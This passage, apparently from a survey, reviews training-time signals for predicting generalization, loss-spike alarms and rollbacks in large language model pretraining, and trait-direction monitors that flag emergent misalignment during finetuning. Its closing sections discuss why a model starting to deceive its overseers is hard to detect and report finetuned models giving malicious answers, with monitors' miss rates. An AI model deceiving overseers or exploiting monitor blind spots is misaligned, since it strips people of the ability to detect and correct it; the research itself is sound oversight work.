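A measure can get a high τ even if it captures the effect of only one setting. One that captured only a network's depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues added a second score to address this. They took three networks that differed in a single setting, calculated τ for those three, and averaged it over all 729 combinations of the other settings. Averaging again over the seven settings gives Ψ. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of just 0.11 because it helps with only one of the seven settings.

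| Measure | What it captures | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | How far the layers can stretch an input | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Parameter count | Size of the network | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Parameter norm | Overall size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Gradient noise after one epoch | Disagreement among gradients early on | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Final training loss | Fit to the training data | 0.15 | 0.15 |
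| Gradient noise at the end | Disagreement among gradients late on | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Path norm | Combined strength of all routes from input to output | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | How small a change to the weights can ruin the fit | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The spectral bound comes from a mathematical theorem, yet networks with higher values generalized better, whichever of the seven settings changed. Reversing its sign would give it the highest τ in the table, since its τ is larger in magnitude than that of sharpness, but the theory gives no reason to do so. Jiang and colleagues also found that most of its predictive power came from tracking depth. Sharpness did best on both scores. It became popular through an empirical observation about batch size, though PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory, now supports it.

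Most of these measures describe a finished network, so they are of little use as warnings. The exception in the table is gradient noise after one epoch, which was a weak predictor. When the networks differed only in depth, it tended to rank them in the wrong order.

The table includes the training loss because Jiang and colleagues stopped each run when its loss reached about 0.01, rather than after a fixed number of epochs. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap. Even so, the small remaining differences in loss predicted the gap better than the parameter norm or early gradient noise did.

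### Averages that hide reversals

Averages like Ψ can also hide a training recipe under which the signal is misleading. Suppose a signal has a rank correlation of 0.9 with final accuracy under nine recipes and −1 under a tenth. The average is 0.71, which looks good, but under the tenth recipe an alarm based on the signal would flag the best runs and miss the worst.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, looked at the worst case for each measure. They compared pairs of recipes that differed in one setting, such as two layers versus three, and trained each recipe with ten seeds. A measure's error was the share of network pairs it put in the wrong order, so random guessing would give an error of 50%. They tested 24 measures with about 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure had at least one pair of recipes for which it was wrong on every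 seed.

A measure can be useful even if it fails a test as harsh as the worst case over thousands of recipe pairs. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, for instance. But it can be hard to guess where a measure will fail. One of the better PAC-Bayes measures did well when depth increased from three layers to four but failed completely when it increased from four to five. It was hard to judge how well the measures predicted the effect of width, because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference in generalization larger than the noise.

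The two studies also differ on which measures work. When only the learning rate changed, sharpness did well in Jiang and colleagues' networks, and the path norm was barely better than chance. Dziugaite and colleagues found that measures based on norms did best for such changes. They mention dropout as one possible reason for such differences, since most of the earlier networks used it and theirs didn't.

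Pooling runs can hide a reversal too. Here are six imaginary networks:

| Depth | Signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1, 2, 3 | 72%, 71%, 70% |
| Deep | 5, 6, 7 | 82%, 81%, 80% |

Across all six networks, the correlation between signal and accuracy is 0.85, but among networks of the same depth it is −1, an example of Simpson's paradox. Someone who chose the signal from the pooled data and then used it to monitor runs of one deep design would take a higher signal to mean higher accuracy, when it actually goes with lower accuracy.

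In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found that pooling models of different depths can reverse a measure's correlation with accuracy. They studied models from a 2020 contest on predicting generalization. In one of the contest's two tasks, the spectral norm generally rose with accuracy among models of equal depth but fell with accuracy when all depths were pooled. The exponent of a curve fitted to each layer's spectrum did the opposite. In theory, lower is better for both measures, so the spectral norm behaved as predicted only in the pooled data, and the exponent only among models of equal depth.

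Depth doesn't change during a training run, so the results within each depth matter more for monitoring. A team that picks a metric using one training recipe has no evidence about whether higher values predict a better or worse outcome under another. It can at least check that direction separately for each setting it expects to change before relying on an average across settings.

### Measures that move when the predictions don't

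The path norm looked fairly reliable in Jiang and colleagues' study, where it had a positive correlation for all seven settings. Zhang and Louis tested it in *Position* (2025) on ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on pictures of clothing. When they used SGD with momentum, a common optimizer, the path norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as they added data. When they used Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, the path norm was about 0.1 and followed no steady trend. Cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000. The test error was much the same in all three cases.

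The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training example. It drifted down with SGD and rose with Adam, so whether an alarm based on its direction went off would have depended on the optimizer.

Part of the reason is that many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. If such a layer follows a set of weights, doubling the weights doesn't change the layer's output. Zhang and Louis prove that, in networks where this holds throughout, two training schedules can give identical predictions at every step while the weights grow much larger under one. Any signal based on raw weight size would then differ greatly between the two runs, even though their predictions are the same.

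Zhang and Louis accept that a signal should respond to the optimizer, since the choice of optimizer can affect what a network learns, but they object to large changes in a measure when the test error and predictions barely move. Stability alone doesn't make a measure useful. The number of parameters is perfectly stable, so tracking it during a run provides no information. One well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was fairly stable, but gave almost the same values for an easy dataset and a hard one.

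They recommend testing any new measure with different optimizers and learning rates, on datasets of different difficulty, and after the network has fitted its training data. A team could test an alarm signal the same way on small models. They also favour measures based on the function a network computes rather than on its weights. But the measure they test depends only on the architecture and the data, so it can't distinguish a healthy run from a failing one that shares both.

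### Forecasts from the first five epochs

In the largest test of plain telemetry, *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 networks for up to 15 epochs each. They used three types of network on two image datasets, giving six combinations, or domains. The runs differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether they used batch normalization.

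At every epoch they logged the training loss, the training accuracy and two internal signals. The first was the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For a sample of up to 200,000 weights, they recorded each weight's gradient on up to 40 batches and calculated

|mean of the gradients| / standard deviation of the gradients,

then averaged over the weights. Gradients of 1, 2 and 3 give a ratio of 2, while gradients of −1, 0 and 1 give 0, because they cancel out. The second was weight-norm growth, (‖θₑ‖ − ‖θ₀‖)/‖θ₀‖, where θ₀ is the list of starting weights and θₑ the weights after epoch *e*. They also measured activation saturation once, at epoch 2. This is the share of units near the output whose activation is zero or below.

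Before developing any forecaster, Naik and colleagues reserved 20% of the configurations for the final evaluation. A forecaster that combined five epochs of telemetry with the four settings explained 92% to 99% of the variance in final accuracy on these configurations, depending on the domain. With one epoch instead of five, it explained 84% to 97%.

These percentages are high partly because the runs were so different. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, final accuracies had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, and the forecaster's typical error was 5.7 points. That is accurate enough to tell a broken run from a working one, but it wouldn't help a team whose runs all finish within two points of one another. The test configurations may also have been close to ones used in development, which Naik and colleagues suggest could help explain the strong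 results after one epoch.

To find out what the internal signals contributed, they compared two forecasters. One used only the loss and accuracy curves, and the other also used the signal-to-noise ratio and weight-norm growth. They made this comparison on the 80% of configurations used for development:

| Dataset | Network | Gain in variance explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 6.0 points | 5.2 to 6.9 |
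| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 3.3 | 2.7 to 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multilayer perceptron | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional network | 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Multilayer perceptron | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The internal signals improve predictions in every domain, but in some the gain is too small to matter. The gain is largest for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the signals cut the average error by 2.6 points, from about 7.5.

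However, adding the four settings to the curves instead of the internal signals cut the error further, to about 4.0 points, and a developer knows the settings before training starts. A fair test would therefore measure how much internal signals improve a forecast that already uses both the curves and the settings. Naik and colleagues say that the signals still help, but the comparison they cite is the one in the table, which leaves out the settings. They also ran each configuration with only one seed, so the data can't show whether internal signals distinguish a good run from a bad one when the settings are identical, which is what someone overseeing a single large run needs to know.

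### Failures and new domains

Naik and colleagues also predicted which runs would fail, either because the loss became infinite or undefined or because accuracy ended below a fixed level. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the forecaster caught 270 of 289 failures and raised 12 false alarms on 493 other runs. If only 2% of runs failed, 44% of its alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. The figure for an ordinary set of runs could be quite different, because Naik and colleagues deliberately oversampled settings near the border between success and failure. Most of the failures the forecaster missed looked normal for five epochs, then either stalled just below the required accuracy or collapsed.

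Forecasters transferred well between the two convolutional designs on the same dataset. The worst transfer for ranking runs was from ResNet-18 to the multilayer perceptron on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC for picking the better half of runs fell to 0.72 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.94 in the other direction. On Fashion-MNIST, transfer between the same two networks worked well both ways. Naik and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for the difference.

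Moving to a new dataset increased the error in predicted accuracy more. A ResNet-18 forecaster trained on CIFAR-10 was off by an average of 31 points on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 4 points for one trained on Fashion-MNIST. Typical accuracy is 22 points higher on Fashion-MNIST, which explains much but not all of the error. The CIFAR-10 forecaster could still identify the better half of runs, with an AUROC of 0.92. That helps a team comparing many runs, but someone with a single run needs a threshold, and setting one requires finished runs from the new domain.

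### Counting transitions in ResNets

A smaller study shows how easily a signal can be a proxy for something the developer already knows. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) fine-tuned networks of 18, 50 and 101 layers in 75 runs. Every five epochs, the study measured class separability, the share of the spread in a layer's activations that lies between classes rather than within them. A five-epoch interval counted as a transition if separability in any of four blocks of layers changed by more than 5% of its starting value.

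Runs with more transitions ended with lower accuracy. The correlation was −0.84 on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. But depth alone did about as well or better:

| Test data | Transition count | Depth | Transition count, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.84 | −0.93 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.87 | −0.86 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | −0.45 | −0.87 | −0.11 |
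| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 |

The last column compares runs only with others of the same architecture, and none of its correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. The transition count mostly reflected which architecture was used. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer networks averaged 0.7 transitions and the 101-layer networks averaged 8.7, which is nearly every interval, since a 50-epoch run has only about ten.

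Jithendrakumar also controlled for depth by assuming that accuracy changes by the same amount with each extra layer. The count still had a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100. But accuracy there fell by 7.6 points from 18 to 50 layers and by only 2.9 from 50 to 101, so a straight line fits poorly. The average count also jumped between 18 and 50 layers and was identical at 50 and 101, so it could make up for the poor fit without containing any information about individual runs.

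None of the seven predictors had a correlation above 0.44 in absolute value on the corrupted images, but depth was still a strong predictor on TinyImageNet. Jithendrakumar describes both as stressed benchmarks on which no signal did well, which is true only of the corrupted images. Depth isn't a universal guide, because deeper networks did worse here but had smaller generalization gaps in Jiang and colleagues' study.

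### What a new signal has to beat

Researchers who design networks automatically have run into the same problem. To avoid training every candidate, they use "zero-cost proxies", which score an untrained network in seconds. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that counting parameters or arithmetic operations is "surprisingly competitive" with the leading proxies. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) similarly finds that no single proxy reliably beats those counts across different kinds of search. One popular proxy is little more than a smoothed parameter count.

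A new signal should therefore compete against everything the team already has. On runs that played no part in choosing the signal, its added value is

*R*²(settings, loss curve and new signal) − *R*²(settings and loss curve),

where *R*² is the share of variance explained. When the settings never change, the comparison is between seeds, and only the loss curve is left to beat.

Few proposals report this number. *OUI as a Structural Observable* (Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) argues for a signal based on how evenly each unit divides a batch of examples. A unit that is active for 30 examples out of 100 scores 30/50, or 0.6, and one that is always active scores 0. In one experiment, the signal distinguished seven weight-decay settings within about the first 15% of training. But the developer chose those settings and so already knew them, and the paper doesn't test what the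 signal adds to predictions based on the settings and the loss curve.

The choice of target can also make a signal look better than it is. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tested how well signals chosen in advance predicted which problems a language model would improve on with further training. The signals captured 54% and 58% of the explainable variance in final accuracy for two models, but only 30% and 24% of the variance in improvement. Final accuracy is easier to predict because it depends heavily on what the model could do at the start. Combining the signals did no better than using the best one alone.

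Rescaling can also make the loss curve a stronger baseline. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that the loss curves of language models of different sizes fall on a single curve after a simple rescaling, if their training settings suit the amount of data. A team can then compare a large run with the curve from small runs, and can sometimes detect a fault early when the large run departs from it. An internal signal that predicts the outcome better than the raw loss might not predict it better than this comparison.

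Still, these studies mostly predict final accuracy, which the training loss often tracks closely. In grokking, the training loss is nearly flat while the network changes inside, so internal signals can provide much more additional information. They can also give earlier warning. In Howe's induction-head experiments, the previous-token score gave warning much earlier than the training loss, although it ranked the runs no better.

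## Loss spikes in large pretraining runs: what developers log and why

Someone who trains thousands of small image networks can discard runs that look like failures in early measurements, but the developers of a large language model usually have one run and have to repair it when it goes wrong. They watch most closely for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

Many spikes last only a few steps before the loss returns to its earlier trend. In a divergence, the loss stays high or keeps rising, and the network stops learning. Teams usually respond with a rollback, which means they resume training from a checkpoint saved before the loss rose and lose all the training done since.

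*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows how much training a rollback discards. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Going back one checkpoint discards at most 8.4 billion tokens of training, less than 0.06% of the run. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or 141 billion tokens.

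Missing a loss spike can waste the rest of a run. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model whose loss didn't recover after a spike. If no one had noticed, training would have continued without converging.

### From manual restarts to automatic monitors

*OPT* (2022), the report on Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, describes at least 35 manual restarts over two months for hardware failures alone. The loss also diverged, and the developers noticed that when it did, the final layer's activations tended to grow suddenly and the loss scaler tended to crash to zero. The loss scaler multiplies the loss so that small gradients don't round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic.

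The developers also lowered the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training, which made the run more stable. Clipping shrinks the gradient whenever its overall size, the gradient norm, exceeds the limit.

By 2025, a program could respond first to a loss spike. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model from the same university as K2-Horizon. The team's alarm goes off when every loss in a window of recent steps exceeds a floor and the highest loss exceeds a second, higher threshold. The floor prevents alarms over a single noisy step, and the higher threshold prevents alarms when the loss is slightly raised but stable. The team let narrow spikes recover and rolled back only wide ones, which had sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tests.

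K2-Horizon uses the same design, with a window of 10 steps, a floor of 0.97 and an upper threshold of 1.2. The paper notes that a team must retune the thresholds if the loss range shifts. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase of training, so ten steps above 0.97 were clearly unusual. The team then changed the data, and the loss was still about 1.01 after 50,000 more steps. Under the old thresholds, most ordinary windows would have stayed above the floor, and one noisy step above 1.2 could have triggered a rollback.

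Both teams also logged the gradient norm, but their automatic monitors use only the loss. K2-V2's developers did act on another internal signal, the parameter norm. When the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, the loss and the parameter norm both almost stopped changing. The developers took this as a sign that learning had stalled, so they kept the learning rate from falling further.

### How attention collapses onto one token

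A loss monitor can show that something is wrong without showing what. The maximum attention logit is more specific, because researchers know how it can make training fail. An attention logit is a head's score for how well token *i*'s query *q* matches token *j*'s key *k*:

*z*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ/√*d*,

where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The head then gives each token a share of its attention proportional to e^*z*.

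Suppose an attention head's logits for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The tokens get 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. If every query and key becomes three times as long without changing direction, the logits become 18, 9 and 0, and the first token gets 99.99%. The head has collapsed onto one token, and small changes to its weights now hardly affect where it attends.

Other researchers had seen this failure in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced it in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate. Their results suggest that the logits grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because they became better aligned. Normalizing the queries and keys before comparing them had fixed the large model, and it also stabilized the small ones.

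### Predicting a divergence from smaller models

Wortsman and colleagues recorded the first layer's maximum logit at step 2,000 of runs planned for 100,000 steps, using several model sizes and learning rates. Every run with a maximum logit above 10,000 diverged. For a learning rate of 0.01, they fitted a curve to the smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would also exceed 10,000. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its maximum logit was close to the prediction.

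Even a method that is right only 5% of the time can make one correct prediction, but another experiment supports the threshold. Wortsman and colleagues forced the logits in a 10-million-parameter network to chosen levels. The loss began to worsen when the logits were around 1,000. At 10,000, the network did worse than a simple model that predicts the next token from the current one alone.

They also looked for undocumented problems by checking how other signals changed with model size. Gradients became smaller in larger models, approaching a typical size of 10⁻⁸. AdamW, the optimizer they used, divides each update by the typical gradient size plus a small constant, which is also 10⁻⁸ by default. When the two are equal, the update is only half as large as intended. An alarm for unusually large gradients would have missed this problem. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter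 model at a high learning rate, which supports this explanation.

Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergences, and small models may be less reliable for predicting sudden spikes. The chemistry model's developers saw no spikes in versions with fewer than ten layers. K2-Horizon's models with 3.7 and 36 billion parameters trained on the same batches at the same peak learning rate, but the smaller one had 226 spikes and the larger one 33. Their architectures differ, so size may not be the reason, but one model's spike count doesn't reliably predict another's.

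### A cap on the logits

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a training run that used the maximum logit to trigger an automatic response. The trillion-parameter model comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and is unrelated to K2-V2. Moonshot used the Muon optimizer because models learn more from each token with it than with AdamW, but Muon also made exploding logits more common. In a trial run of a 53-billion-parameter model, the maximum logit quickly passed 1,000.

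A possible cause, according to the report, is that Muon's updates are equally strong in all directions in weight space, while AdamW's concentrate on a few. Muon may therefore be more likely to strengthen directions in which the weights are already large.

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks each head's maximum logit *S* after every training step. If *S* is above a cap τ, the program rescales the weights that produce the head's queries and keys:

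γ = τ/*S*, *W*_q ← √γ *W*_q, *W*_k ← √γ *W*_k.

With a cap of 100, a head whose logit reaches 400 has γ = 0.25. Both sets of weights shrink by half, so the same inputs would now give a logit of 100. Kimi K2's own attention layers need a slightly different split.

Kimi K2 has 61 layers of 64 heads, so the program monitors 3,904 signals and checks each one separately against a cap of 100. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads, about 496, exceeded the cap at least once. All of them later fell below it, and the cap stopped having any effect. The loss showed no spikes during training on 15.5 trillion tokens.

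Moonshot didn't train an uncapped model of the same size, so this run can't show how many spikes the cap prevented, or how many of the 496 heads would have stabilized without it. But unnecessary clips seem to do little harm. In a test with two 3-billion-parameter models, a cap of only 30 hardly changed the loss. A team can accept a high false alarm rate when the response does so little harm.

However, the response can do harm. *Motif 3* (2026) used QK-Clip in a model where several heads share the same keys. In early experiments, repeated clipping shrank the shared key weights almost to zero, so the developers changed how they split the correction between queries and keys. QK-Clip also doesn't guarantee stability. In *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), it was unstable at high learning rates, and in *Musec* (2026), training with Muon and QK-Clip diverged at the highest learning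 rate tested.

These reports describe the following signals and responses:

| Report | Signals | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *OPT* | Loss, loss scaler, final-layer activations, gradient norm | Changes to training settings by hand |
| *Kimi K2* | Maximum logit of each head | Automatic rescaling |
| *K2-V2* | Loss, gradient norm, parameter norm | Automatic rollback based on the loss; learning-rate floor set by hand |
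| *Motif 3* | Maximum logit of each head | Automatic rescaling |
| *K2-Horizon* | Loss, gradient norm | Automatic restart based on the loss; deeper rollbacks by hand |

### Spikes that needed no response

K2-V2, Kimi K2 and K2-Horizon report no false alarm rates for their alarm rules. These rates are hard to measure because once a team rolls back a run, nobody finds out whether the loss would have recovered.

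*K2-Horizon* allows a partial estimate because it counts spikes both in the history of each final model and on the branches the team discarded. It counts a spike when the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median.

| Parameters | Spikes in the final model's history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks of more than 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3 |
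| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion | 154 | 222 | 40 |

Training continued through 420 of 431 spikes, excluding those in the 7- and 375-billion-parameter models, which were much less stable. A rule that rolled back at every spike would have caused hundreds of unnecessary rollbacks. This supports the K2-V2 team's decision to respond only to wide spikes.

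The discarded spikes are harder to interpret because the count includes repeated attempts at the same steps. Near step 200,520 of the largest model's first phase, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times. If every attempt ended in a spike, those attempts account for nearly a fifth of the model's 222 discarded spikes. Training got past this point only after engineers went back a further 500 steps.

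Something similar had happened about 1,000 steps earlier. Five attempts spiked within a few steps of one another. For the sixth, the team went back about 3,500 steps and passed the same point without a spike. The spike therefore seems to have depended on the network's state as well as the data at that step. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) also found that avoiding the examples that triggered spikes wasn't enough to prevent them. Adding learnable scaling factors to the normalization layers removed most of them.

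K2-Horizon's developers also tested whether the gradient norm gives advance warning. They modelled the chance that a spike begins at each step of the largest model's training. When the norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation above normal, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Readings from 11 to 100 steps earlier didn't help predict spikes.

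An alarm based on a rise in the gradient norm would nearly always be wrong. In the first phase of the final model's history, the loss spiked about once every 2,500 steps. Even a norm two standard deviations above normal would raise the chance of a spike at the next step only to about 1 in 700. The developers say the rise may be part of the spike itself. The norm exceeded the clipping limit on about 1.5% of steps in that phase, or more than 3,000 steps, but the developers don't report how many of these had no spike nearby.

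The maximum logit provides a clearer example of a false alarm. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used open model, and found 26 to 28 heads above Kimi K2's cap of 100. An alarm set at 100 would have fired on all those heads from the start, yet the largest logit stayed within 1% of its starting value during further training.

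The paper attributes the high readings to constants that this model adds to its queries and keys, so a level that is safe in one architecture may indicate a problem in another. Measuring growth from each head's starting level makes more sense, but it still produced false alarms. One run with caps 10% above each head's early maximum triggered eight clips, although the paper concludes that the model didn't need clipping.

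### Twenty-one statistics on the same spikes

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, compared 21 warning statistics on small transformers learning addition modulo 97. They set each threshold on one group of runs, allowing at most two false alarms per 10,000 steps, and tested it on 23 spikes in new runs. A warning counted as correct if it came within the 500 steps before a spike. These are some of the results:

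| Statistic | Spikes caught, out of 23 | False alarms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest recent loss | 23 | 2.34 |
| Roughness of the loss | 23 | 2.44 |
| Lowest recent gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 |
| Lowest attention entropy | 15 | 1.59 |
| Largest recent update | 15 | 2.34 |
| Lowest recent weight norm | 14 | 3.40 |
| Maximum attention logit | 4 | 1.70 |

Roughness compares the step-to-step changes in the logarithm of the loss with its overall variation. The published rates imply about 94,000 scored steps, so roughness caught 23 spikes and raised about 23 false alarms. That would be accurate enough to trigger a response that takes little compute, but not a rollback to a much earlier checkpoint.

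The maximum logit came last of all 21, probably because these spikes have a different cause. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces spikes of this kind to low-precision arithmetic. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients almost vanish, then suddenly reappear at least 40 times larger and disrupt the network's training. This would explain why a very low loss or gradient norm was such a good warning. Either would be a poor warning for a large language model, whose loss never gets close to zero. K2-Horizon's largest model, for example, ended its first phase with a loss of 0.88.

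A third mechanism is curvature that is too high for the learning rate. Near a bowl-shaped minimum with curvature λ, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows when λ exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1, that limit is 20. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so each step ends further away.

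*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) applies this limit to Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. Adam divides its updates by a running average of gradient size. When gradients shrink, this average falls and the effective steps grow, which can push training past the limit. The paper's first predictor was too noisy to time spikes precisely, but a refined version matched all seven spikes in one small transformer run. The refined version still needs to be tested on runs that weren't used to develop it. In a larger model, the gradient norms of some layers fell before a spike, so a monitor set to detect only rising norms would miss this change.

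Knowing one mechanism behind loss spikes therefore helps only if that mechanism is causing the spike. The maximum logit is a sensible signal to monitor in a model trained with Muon, but a low maximum logit is not evidence that no spike is coming.

### Why this is easier than monitoring behaviour

Developers can choose signals that warn of loss spikes partly by trial and error, because spikes are common. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter run had 509, including those on discarded branches. Each spike shows up in the loss immediately, so a team can quickly see whether a warning was right.

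Unnecessary interventions also waste little training. Forty unnecessary restarts, each losing 250 steps, would waste 10,000 of the 450,000 steps used to train K2-Horizon's largest model, or about 2%. An unnecessary clip wastes far less than a restart.

A rare change in behaviour, such as a model beginning to deceive its overseers, is harder to monitor than a loss spike. It might happen once in a run or not at all, so the team can't use the run to reliably estimate how often a monitor would miss it. The loss may not move when it happens, and the team may discover the change only much later, through a test that could itself be wrong. To roll back, the team needs to know roughly when the change began, and retraining on the same data might reproduce it.

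Capping a signal of deception would also be riskier than capping attention logits. QK-Clip works because large logits are part of the fault, so reducing them repairs it. If a signal merely accompanies deception, forcing it down could remove the warning and leave the deception in place. Researchers can finetune models to show some changes in behaviour more often, but that doesn't provide a repair that is as reliable and takes as little compute.

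## Emergent misalignment in finetuning: chosen directions against learned ones

Researchers can produce one worrying change in behaviour on demand by finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. This lets them measure how often a monitor misses the change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), finetuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did finetuning on insecure code presented as educational.

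Most later studies measure emergent misalignment by having a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 pre-registered questions. The choice of questions could change an alarm's miss rate just as much, because it determines which checkpoints count as misaligned.

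### Turning a trait into a direction

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a vector of several thousand numbers. To find a direction for honesty, researchers record these vectors while the model follows instructions to be honest, then again while it follows instructions to deceive. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

*d* = (*h*₊ − *h*₋)/‖*h*₊ − *h*₋‖,

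where *h*₊ is the average vector with the trait and *h*₋ the average without it. If *h*₊ is (4, 3) and *h*₋ is (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and *d* is (0.6, 0.8).

To monitor finetuning, a program gives each checkpoint the same neutral prompts and measures how far the average vector has moved along *d*. If the average vector has moved by (−1, −2), the change in honesty is −1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −2.2.

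Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced an early monitor of this kind in *Persona Vectors*. Their procedure for finding a trait's direction needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the procedure to models finetuned on bad advice or on answers in the voice of an evil character. Training examples that moved the model further along the "evil" direction led to more evil answers afterwards.

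That relationship doesn't show how often an alarm would be right. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the "evil" vector for four open models and tested it as an alarm. The alarm missed only 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but fired on 25.5% of the safe ones.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints could still steer the finished model's behaviour, so they seem stable enough to choose before finetuning. But there are many to choose from, since *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts directions for 53 traits.

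### Seven traits on 468 checkpoints

Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits from earlier work on AI safety: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and paired each instruction with 30 questions. They extracted the directions before any finetuning and never changed them.

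The four models had 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Nghiem and colleagues finetuned them with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each run used 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints, one every ten steps. At each checkpoint, the monitor measured the change along all seven directions on 115 neutral prompts. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

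They fitted a separate forest for each model on runs with four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mixture with some harmful requests. They tested each forest on runs with three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. With three seeds per dataset, the test covered 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. At 217 of these checkpoints, more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned.

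The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and fired on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). At these error rates, about half of its alarms would be correct if only 2% of checkpoints were dangerous.

The labels are noisy because each model answered 72 questions only once per checkpoint. When all 72 answers could be scored, a checkpoint was labeled dangerous if at least five were misaligned. A model that gives misaligned answers 4% of the time would reach five about 16% of the time. The monitor probably couldn't have done so well if many checkpoints had been close to this threshold, so runs that change more gradually would probably be harder to monitor.

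Here is how it compares with alarms built from other signals on the same checkpoints:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven PCA directions | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main axis of the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Drift size | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
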